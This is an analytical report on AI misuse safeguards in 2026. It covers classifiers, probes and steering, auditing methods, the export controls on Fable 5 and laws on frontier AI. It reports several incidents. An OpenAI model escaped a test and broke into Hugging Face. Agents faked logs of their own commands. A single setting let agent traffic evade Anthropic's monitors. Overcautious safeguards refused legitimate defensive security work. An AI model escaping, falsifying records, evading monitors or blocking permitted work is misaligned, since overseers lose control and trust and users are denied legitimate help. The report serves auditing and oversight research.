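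The update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. If the mix of requests stayed the same, at least that share of biology fallbacks at launch came from requests that Anthropic later decided Fable 5 could answer. But Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the figure more narrowly, as a drop in fallbacks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Both descriptions could be roughly right if such questions had caused nearly all the fallbacks. Under either description, the update may have helped virologists very little.

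Anthropic reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session with Fable 5.1. It also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, which is too generous because part of the drop came from the new rule on searching source code for flaws.

Anthropic's billing rules suggest that its cyber classifiers still make the most mistakes. The company charges for requests blocked before any output in biology, distillation and frontier AI development, where it says its false-positive rates are lowest. It doesn't charge for other requests blocked at that stage, including cyber requests. A biologist whose harmless request contained 100,000 tokens of new material would therefore pay $1 at Fable 5.1's price for the block, and then pay for Opus's answer. (Anthropic gives a credit toward the cost of processing the conversation a second time.)

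The safeguards also lower Fable's scores on some benchmarks. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have the same weights, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable scored 55.8%. Fable's safeguards had passed some tasks to Opus. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a gap of only 0.7 percentage points between the 5.2 models on a test of scientific research. These are different tests, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the safeguards improved.

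### Complaints from defenders

*Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, 2026) describes how a developer asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they were building. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard then stopped the work. The developer finished with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which demonstrated the flaw, helped fix it and checked the repair.

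Anthropic says anyone can use its generally available models to review code and patch known issues, so blocking the repair looks like a false positive. Demonstrating that a flaw is exploitable is closer to what Anthropic restricts. The developer needed to do both, and many defenders probably do too, because a team with hundreds of possible flaws has to learn which ones matter.

Bianco (2026) describes a more serious case in *The safety penalty*. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. When Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, the model refused. Switching to the open-weight GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response. Bianco, who writes for the security company Cisco Talos, doesn't name the cloud model or say whether the refusal came from its training or from a classifier.

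Bianco argues that attackers avoid such delays by choosing open-weight models with few restrictions, so the safeguards mainly slow defenders. He advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative ready. His argument is convincing for work that open models already do well. For work that only the strongest models can do, the safeguards also hinder attackers, at least until open models catch up. Until then, the effect on defenders depends largely on how quickly they can get a less restricted model.

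### What verified access requires

Companies can loosen a safeguard for users whose identity and work they have checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October, each with looser cyber safeguards on recent Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
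| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations must give their legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant must describe their security work, and organizations must also confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, Defense Access requires phishing-resistant authentication and no longer permits long-lived keys.

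Red Team Access also requires background checks, devices that the organization controls and limits on outbound network traffic. A penetration-testing firm must show a recognized accreditation or similar proof. A smaller firm without one can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent client reference or redacted report. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organization.

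Some legitimate organizations may still not qualify. In the October version of the page, Anthropic says it considers whether a government could force an applicant to share its access, and is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. By default, approval covers only an organization's own systems, so a security firm needs separate permission to work for clients. A classifier may block permitted work even for approved users.

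The program suits a security team that can apply before it needs help. It is less useful to a developer who finds a flaw and needs help immediately, although the two-day target is shorter than the seven business days Anthropic aimed for in October. The ./techtipsy developer objected to the wait, but also to the ID check and data retention, which a faster review wouldn't change.

Data retention was also a burden for ordinary customers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists mandatory 30-day retention among the launch terms. Anthropic has since let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without retention, and it is developing a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage.

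Biologists waited longer for access. In late August, Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to Opus models. By the release of Fable 5.1, it had enrolled the first participants in a Life Sciences Verification Program developed with the US government, but only certain US organizations had access to Mythos 5.1. Life scientists can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through the program.

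OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. After considering biosafety and security controls, it offers a less restricted service to select institutions that have service agreements with it, so an independent biologist would have trouble qualifying.

### Computing costs

The controls now take fairly little computation to run. Anthropic's first published pair of classifiers added 23.7% to the computation for serving the model. Its probe cascade used 3.5% as much computation as a later pair of classifiers. If both pairs added about the same percentage to the computation for serving their models, the cascade would add less than 1%.

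Steering should take about as little computing as a probe. Activation capping needs one dot product and one scaled addition at each layer it changes. Capping 16 layers with 4,096 activations each takes about 262,000 operations per token, compared with 377,000 for the 46-layer probe described earlier.

The rank-8 adapter described earlier would add about 0.4% to the computation for its matrix. The provider can avoid this by merging the adapter into the weights, but then it can't switch the adapter off for harmless requests. An unlearned model takes the same amount of computation to run as the original.

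Prompt modification costs more when the added instruction is long. At Fable 5.1's list price, processing a 500-token instruction for the first time would cost half a cent. If the servers can reuse the stored result, each later use would cost about a hundredth of a cent.

### Keeping the controls working

Companies have published very little about upkeep. The best public example is the August biology update, which took several weeks and covered one subject for one model. Anthropic also had to distribute the update, which reached its own apps and platform before the cloud services that resell Claude. But much of the work went into rules and training data, which a company can reuse for its next model.

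A company can't reuse a probe on a new model, because the thousandth activation in one model has no fixed relation to the thousandth in another. The company has to train a new probe and set the threshold again. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November, and each new set of weights would have needed its own probe.

The provider can often keep the same external classifier because it reads text, but still needs to test it with the new model. For example, a stronger model might follow a cipher that its predecessor couldn't, and the old classifier might not recognize that cipher.

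Steering probably needs more upkeep than a probe. For each model, the provider has to compute new vectors and choose the layers and strength again. Conditional steering also needs a threshold that works across languages. The provider then has to check that the vectors haven't weakened refusals on other subjects or changed the scores of any probes that read the steered activations.

After a weight change, the provider needs to repeat many of its pre-release tests, because the edit may have affected behavior unrelated to its target. Switchable adapters require even more testing. If a provider has separate adapters for cybersecurity, biology and AI research, and a request can trigger more than one, it has eight combinations to test. An overly broad unlearning run also takes longer to fix than an overly strict classifier, because the provider may have to restore the earlier weights and retrain.

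The table ranks the controls roughly by the resources needed to run them, from least to most. The upkeep ratings are judgments, since no company has published comparable figures. Compute is relative to the older pair of classifiers, set at 100. The refusal rates include correct refusals. They come from Anthropic's classifiers for weapons content, so controls on broader subjects would affect more people.

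| Control | Running cost | Upkeep (no public figures) | Effect on legitimate users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent weight edit | None beyond the model itself | High | Affects everyone; no public figure for a product |
| Steering | Very low; no public figure for a product | High | Can change unrelated answers; no public figure for a product |
| Switchable adapter | Low; no public figure for a product | High | Depends on the detector and side effects; no public figure |
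| Prompt modification | Low, depending on length; no public figure | Low | Can make answers vaguer; no public figure |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | Medium | 0.050% of traffic refused |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | Medium | 0.073% of traffic refused |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 | Medium | 0.038% of traffic refused |

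## What would an outside auditor need in order to check each control?

Most of the published figures on how well these controls work, and on what they cost, come from the companies that run them. Suppose Anthropic tells an auditor that a probe screens Fable 5's traffic for cyberattacks. The auditor has four claims to check:

1. *Existence*: the probe is part of the product.
2. *Version*: the probe now running is the one that testers attacked.
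3. *Coverage*: it screens all the traffic it should.
4. *Effectiveness*: it catches cyberattacks without flagging too much else.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. For example, a probe can have excellent test results and still give no protection on a cloud service that doesn't run it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar approach to a different risk, models that covertly work against their developers. Evaluators would try to verify or falsify each of a developer's specific safety claims.

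### The access each claim requires

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access adds all of them.

These levels don't quite fit safeguards, because many safeguards are outside the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so an auditor who studied only the weights could not tell which product was more restricted. The auditor would also need the classifiers, their thresholds and the *serving system*, the software that determines which checks run on a request and what happens if a check flags it.

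In the table, "ordinary use" means sending requests as a customer would.

| Control | Existence | Version | Coverage | Effectiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input filter | Ordinary use, if blocks are visible | Classifier code, serving system | Logs, serving system | Ordinary use for attacks; logs for false positives |
| Output classifier | Ordinary use, if blocks are visible | Classifier code, serving system | Logs, serving system | Ordinary use for attacks; logs for false positives |
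| Probe | Classifier code, serving system | Classifier code, weights, serving system | Logs, serving system | Activations, and a way to switch the probe off |
| Steering | Activations, serving system | Vectors, weights, serving system | Logs, serving system | Serving system with steering on and off |
| Weight change | Weights before and after | Weights, serving system | Serving system | Weights, including permission to retrain them |

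A customer can see that a request was blocked, but often can't tell which control blocked it. To find out what a probe contributes, the auditor has to switch it off and repeat the attacks.

Steering does not change the stored weights, so checking them would not reveal it. An auditor with a copy of the weights could instead run the exact text that the live model received and compare the resulting activations with those in the live system. The two sets should match, apart from small rounding differences, unless something has altered the live activations. This comparison would also expose a switchable adapter, which a check of the original weights would miss.

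Weight edits need the deepest access, because the auditor should also try to bring back "forgotten" knowledge by retraining the model.

### Why silent degradation is hard to prove

A visible block is fairly easy to test from outside. If an auditor sends 300 randomly chosen harmful requests of one kind and the service blocks them all, the auditor can be 95% confident that the service misses fewer than about 1% of such requests. The auditor can't infer much from this result about how the service would handle a new jailbreak, but doesn't have to rely on the company's word for it.

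A silently weakened answer may look like an ordinary mistake, so the auditor has to compare success rates. Suppose a model normally completes 80% of a set of tasks, and a hidden restriction lowers this to 75%. The number of tasks needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. The constant 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With $p_1 = 0.80$ and $p_2 = 0.75$, the formula gives about 1,090 tasks per group, or 2,180 in total. Giving both groups the same tasks could reduce this number, because some tasks are harder than others.

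A well-funded auditor could run that many tasks. Getting a comparison group is harder, because it requires an unrestricted version of the same model, which only the company can supply. Without that version, the auditor can compare two wordings of one task, as a competitor might. But if both wordings trigger the restriction, the success rates will match and the auditor will miss it.

The auditor also needs to know which tasks to test. Anthropic's hidden restriction on AI development was expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. If it had cut success on those requests from 80% to 40%, average success across all traffic would have fallen by 0.012 percentage points. Detecting that drop in random traffic would take about 174 million tasks in each group being compared. If every task triggered the restriction, about 20 per group would be enough.

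Even if an auditor found a clear difference between today's model and last month's, they couldn't tell from that alone what caused it. The company might have rewritten the system prompt or adopted a cheaper way of running the model. Someone with access to the serving system can find out whether a suspected restriction is the cause by switching it off and leaving everything else unchanged.

### Safeguards change without a new model name

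In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic says that system prompts and classifier settings differ between products and are "updated on a different cadence than model releases". It therefore describes its results for Fable 5 on harmful requests as a snapshot from early June.

The snapshot soon went out of date. Fable 5 switched to a visible fallback in June, got a new cyber classifier in July and received a biology update in August, so at least four configurations had the same name in less than three months. Two must have run at the same time in August, because the biology update didn't reach every service at once.

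This *version drift* can make an accurate test result misleading. The UK AI Security Institute attacked the launch version of the cyber safeguards, so its findings don't automatically apply to the July classifier. A company can also change a threshold in seconds, which alters what gets through without changing any model's weights.

An auditor needs an identifier for the whole configuration, not just a model name. The configuration consists of the model's weights, the classifiers and probes, their thresholds, the system prompt, and the rules for routing requests. If the company records this identifier with every test and every change, the auditor can see which parts have changed since a test and which attacks to repeat.

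### Can activation controls be made readable?

An auditor who receives a linear probe gets a list of several thousand numbers and has to work out from examples what the probe treats as a cyberattack. *GAVEL*, a research system by Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), replaces the probe's single score with rules that a person can read.

The researchers defined 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, posing as a human, creating content, or telling someone to click on something. For each element, they had GPT-4.1 write example sentences. They then told the monitored model to think about the element while revising each sentence, and recorded the model's activations. They trained a small neural network to recognize the elements from these activations.

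A person then combines the elements into rules. The rule for phishing, which means tricking people into giving up information, is

$$\text{create content} \wedge (\text{click or enter} \vee \text{provide something} \vee \text{personal information})$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". The rule fires if the required elements have all appeared in the conversation, even at different points. The system can then show which rule fired and which words triggered it. The company can change the rule without retraining the detector, provided that it uses existing elements.

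An auditor can find problems in GAVEL's rules by reading them, before running any tests. The rule for election propaganda combines "create content" with "electoral politics", which, read literally, also covers a student's request for an essay on voting systems. An ordinary probe could have the same flaw, but an auditor would discover it only if they happened to test such a request.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and romance scams. For each kind, they used 100 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. On Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, GAVEL's average AUROC was 0.99 and its false-positive rate was close to zero. A conventional classifier trained on the same kinds of misuse flagged 7% of the harmless conversations on average, and 35% of those related to phishing. GAVEL added less than 1% to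 the model's running time.

GAVEL's results on general conversation were less consistent. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of conversations from one public collection and 8.8% from another, UltraChat. Broad rules, like the one on elections, may partly explain the 8.8% rate, which is far too high for a system that blocks customers. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training sentences and the main test conversations, which may have made the task easier than real traffic.

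GAVEL did well against attacks designed for text filters. When the researchers padded harmful conversations with harmless chatter, GPT-4 acting as a judge caught only 12% of the conversations that encouraged delusions, while GAVEL caught more than 85% in every category. But they left attacks designed for GAVEL itself to future work. An attacker who knew the rules might be able to write a phishing message without activating one of the required elements.

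An auditor can read the rules but not the network that recognizes the elements, so they would still have to test whether "making a threat" fires on threats and not on, say, a crime novel. The example sentences are plain text and can be reused on any model, so an auditor with access to the activations could write a separate set and run it on the company's model.

All four models used to test GAVEL were small, with 4 to 8 billion weights, and SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) still described it as a research project in July. GAVEL also makes only detection more readable. A rule can trigger steering, but the researchers didn't test that, and an auditor couldn't learn from reading the rule what the steering does to the answer.

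### Auditors inside the company

Coverage is the hardest claim to check from outside, because customers know only how the service treated their own requests. In an *embedded assessment*, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper by Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), describes two early cases, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.

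In March 2026, one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The monitoring didn't cover agents running outside Claude Code. It also missed the subagents that an agent starts to help with its work, because of a bug that Anthropic fixed within a day. Changing a single software setting made traffic look as if it came from somewhere else, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR thought someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have been very unlikely to notice this last flaw.

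OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but its monitors for written reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests in which its models broke into Hugging Face. Even high coverage can leave out the most dangerous activity. Random checks may also miss the gap, because if 0.1% of requests are uncovered, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. An auditor would do better to list every route to the model, including apps, cloud services and special access programs, and test each one.

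Working at a company's offices doesn't guarantee an auditor full access or a full public report. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, worked at OpenAI's offices in July and August to investigate how its agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident. The visit was planned for two days but took six. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, mostly using AI agents that were often unreliable, and spent roughly $400,000 on computing credits. They could not query the model involved, and OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the work.

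Because findings go out of date quickly, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance, rising from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

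Companies have begun to give outside evaluators more access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team began receiving employee-like access in October and will publish its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

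Little of this work concerns the filters that customers encounter. Apollo is studying whether models undermine their own training or oversight. The GovAI paper focuses on companies' internal use of AI, and its non-exhaustive list of other possible subjects omits customer-facing misuse filters. But the methods would transfer easily. An evaluator who can trace an agent's traffic through Anthropic's monitors could also trace a customer's request through its classifiers and run the on-and-off comparison needed to check silent degradation.

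### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

An embedded evaluator still relies on the company's records. A *tamper-evident log* makes it possible to detect later changes to them. Each entry comes with a hash computed from the entry and the previous hash:

$$H_i = \text{Hash}(H_{i-1},\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ might record which classifiers ran on a request, their versions and their verdicts. If the company regularly gives the latest hash to an outsider, it can't alter an earlier entry without changing every later hash, so its log would no longer match the outsider's copy.

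A tamper-evident log can't prove that an entry was true or that the company recorded everything. In the Hugging Face investigation, about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts, and agents' faked records of their own commands affected about 7% of the transcripts that the evaluators reviewed. Such a log would have preserved those false records. An auditor can partly address missing entries by sending requests from accounts that look ordinary, so that the company can't treat them differently, and checking that each request appears in the log.

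### Proof from the hardware

A company can also use a computer's hardware to show which software handled a request. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a machine that isolates a program from the machine's operator. When the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of its code. The hardware can then sign a statement, called an attestation, that contains this hash and a hash of a particular request and answer. Anyone with the public code can compute the expected hash and check it against the one in the attestation.

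Jin, Duan and colleagues used this method in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) to show that an AI agent's answer had passed through a particular safety filter. In their tests, verification detected every attempt to change the filter's code, the signed statement or the answer. The protected setup took 34% longer on average, and its machine cost about 18 times as much as an ordinary one suitable for the agent, though both cost less than 20 cents an hour.

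The proof covers only the program that called the models, because the agent used GPT-5.1 through an outside service and the filter model, Llama Guard 3, also ran elsewhere. Llama Guard caught only 54% of unsafe content in the test, so a valid attestation would have accompanied many unsafe answers. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise such an attestation as proof of safety.

Two later designs cover more of the system. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), the protected software compares the hashes of the model's files with expected values and refuses to load the model if they differ. This directly addresses the version claim, since editing the weights would change their hash. Adding a steering vector should also change the measured software, unless the approved software can load new vectors from outside. *KNOX* (2026) describes signed statements for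 every step of a model's run. One ties the policy in force to the inputs that produced it, so nobody can later substitute a more permissive policy.

Embedded assessment is the remedy already tried inside frontier companies, though so far mainly on other subjects. The evidence for hardware proof comes from research systems, and Jin and colleagues' demonstration ran on a single modest cloud machine. A frontier provider would have to attest a model spread over many chips, along with its probes, classifiers and routing rules, and repeat the attestation after every update.

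Another obstacle is that Jin and colleagues' method requires a public filter, which attackers can study, while companies keep their classifiers private. An embedded auditor could inspect and test a private classifier, then publish only its hash. Customers could then check, without seeing how the classifier works, that the approved version had handled their requests.

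## What can governments demand, and what did they check in 2026?

METR and Apollo Research gained access to AI companies by agreement, but a government could demand access by law. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used export controls rather than an audit or an AI law.

### The order of June 12

A week before the release, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order requiring agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The framework would let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

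Fable 5 came out on June 9, before the framework existed. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around the model's cyber safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the workaround on June 11 during a call about something else with White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

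Anthropic says that at about 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. It required a license before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

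In the letter, Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies that the Commerce Department had never used, granted by the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of the letter. Export-control experts doubted that the power applied, because customers use these models remotely and the regulations don't control remote access. The government didn't publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that Commerce often sends such private letters to chip exporters but had never sent one this broad.

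### How serious was the bypass?

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had separately read a report it believed was behind the order. It said the jailbreak had turned up a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find.

According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), officials described a much worse problem, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. The article includes no test result to support this. Axios also mentions at least five other companies but reports only that they called officials, so it's unclear whether any of them found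 the workaround independently.

The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded, and outsiders can't settle which account is right. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it (Semafor, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate (quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). People close to Anthropic say that the first call came without details and that the company never refused.

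The severity is easier to check, because anyone with the report can try the same tasks on other models. Anthropic did so and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. The post also disclosed that Fable 5 had in one case written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, a fact missing from the first statement. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

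Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the report and agreed with Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris called the behavior ordinary defensive work. However, Anthropic had chosen Moussouris to read the report, and most of the more than 80 security executives and experts who signed a letter against the controls hadn't seen it. Still, the published evidence favors Anthropic's view of what the researchers obtained. It is weaker evidence of what a determined attacker might have obtained by developing the technique further.

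The jailbreak also doesn't fully explain the order. Lutnick's letter also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. He said he was worried that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off that customer, a telecom firm, without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

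### Who tested the fix?

On June 26, Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new cyber classifier. Anthropic says it trained the classifier in close cooperation with the government, but it doesn't say in its post who measured the block rate of over 99% or how many attempts the figure covers.

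The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's own summary, and it doesn't include an attack success rate, number of hours or list of tasks. It also seems at odds with the order, since by this account the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had supposedly created the emergency.

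Moussouris had predicted that nobody could remove the behavior without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique but acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging. After the relaunch, Anthropic also published a list of the cyber harms that the classifiers are and are not meant to prevent, along with its draft scale for rating jailbreaks. Outside testers can use the list to tell a failure from permitted work, which the June dispute had made very difficult.

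Lutnick's June 30 letter lists Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the license requirement but set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic separately said it would give government partners early access to its models and safeguards, and share new safeguards for independent testing after significant jailbreaks.

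Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Such approval is hard to distinguish from licensing, which Trump's order had disclaimed four weeks earlier. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, and OpenAI complied, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

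*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a standing process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency. The two would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, rate its severity and match the response to the rating. Testing other companies' models would have addressed the main factual dispute in June, and someone with the jailbreak report could probably have done it in a day or two.

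### What the laws require

A company can publish an excellent safety plan without giving anyone a way to check it. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act differ mostly in how much they require beyond such a plan.

The EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes when training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by attacking it, to reduce the risks it finds, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. Under Articles 91 to 93, the European Commission can demand documents and other information, evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. From August 2, 2026, the Commission can fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

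Article 92 lets the Commission request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. This access is enough to test a visible filter by attacking it. To check for silent weakening, the Commission would also need access to the serving system with the safeguard switched on and off. Article 92 doesn't mention classifiers, thresholds or logs, but the Commission could request information about them under Article 91.

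The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, a company sends the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and, for each model, a report that describes the safeguards and justifies the release. The company also commits to safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. This commitment comes closest to a duty to prove that safeguards work, but the code sets no maximum rate of successful attacks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined.

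SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies on public disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must describe how they use outsiders to assess their safeguards, but the law doesn't require them to hire any. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company could break this rule by inventing test results for a classifier, but not by truthfully reporting that the classifier is weak.

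California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, certain deaths and injuries, and models that deceive their developers in ways that increase catastrophic risk. A jailbreak found in testing doesn't qualify by itself, so Anthropic probably would not have had to report Amazon's finding.

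New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to follow California's law closely. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Lawmakers dropped an earlier provision that would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have forced companies to defend the strength of their safeguards, not just describe them.

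| Law | Publish a plan | Report incidents | Give access to the model | Prove safeguards work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and code | Plan goes to the AI Office; the code requires a public summary only in some cases | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Yes, if the Commission requests it | Partly: testing and a written justification, but no pass mark |
| SB 53 | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | No | No, but false claims are illegal |
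| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yes | 72 hours | No | No |

### Testing by invitation

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, has no legal power to demand a model. It tests models when companies agree, as Anthropic did before launching Fable 5. CAISI's testing of safeguards also depends on agreements with developers.

Government testers can be demanding even when a company invites them. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government teams built a system that improves attacks automatically, and used it to turn a weaker jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic used the result to improve its safeguards. But a company that expects an embarrassing result can decline the test or offer less access, and the public may never find out.

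The White House finished designing its own voluntary tests in August. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the tests measure how well the most advanced models can hack. An official gave no details about the metrics or how the government would report results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later reported that the White House still hadn't released its testing framework. A test of hacking skill can show that a model needs strong safeguards, but it doesn't measure whether the safeguards work.

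Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that the June order also gives much of the responsibility for testing to the National Security Agency and other security bodies, instead of making CAISI the central tester. CAISI has continued to work with companies. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), which calls the center CAISSI.

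### Grok, a restriction that anyone could try

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. On January 14, X said it had stopped all users, including paying ones, from using Grok's account to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

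Checking this promise required no special access. Nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to sexualize them. Grok did so for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, often after being told that the person didn't consent. The fall could be partly chance, and the reporters chose the prompts themselves. But they made plain requests rather than using sophisticated jailbreaks, and even a much lower rate would have contradicted the announcement.

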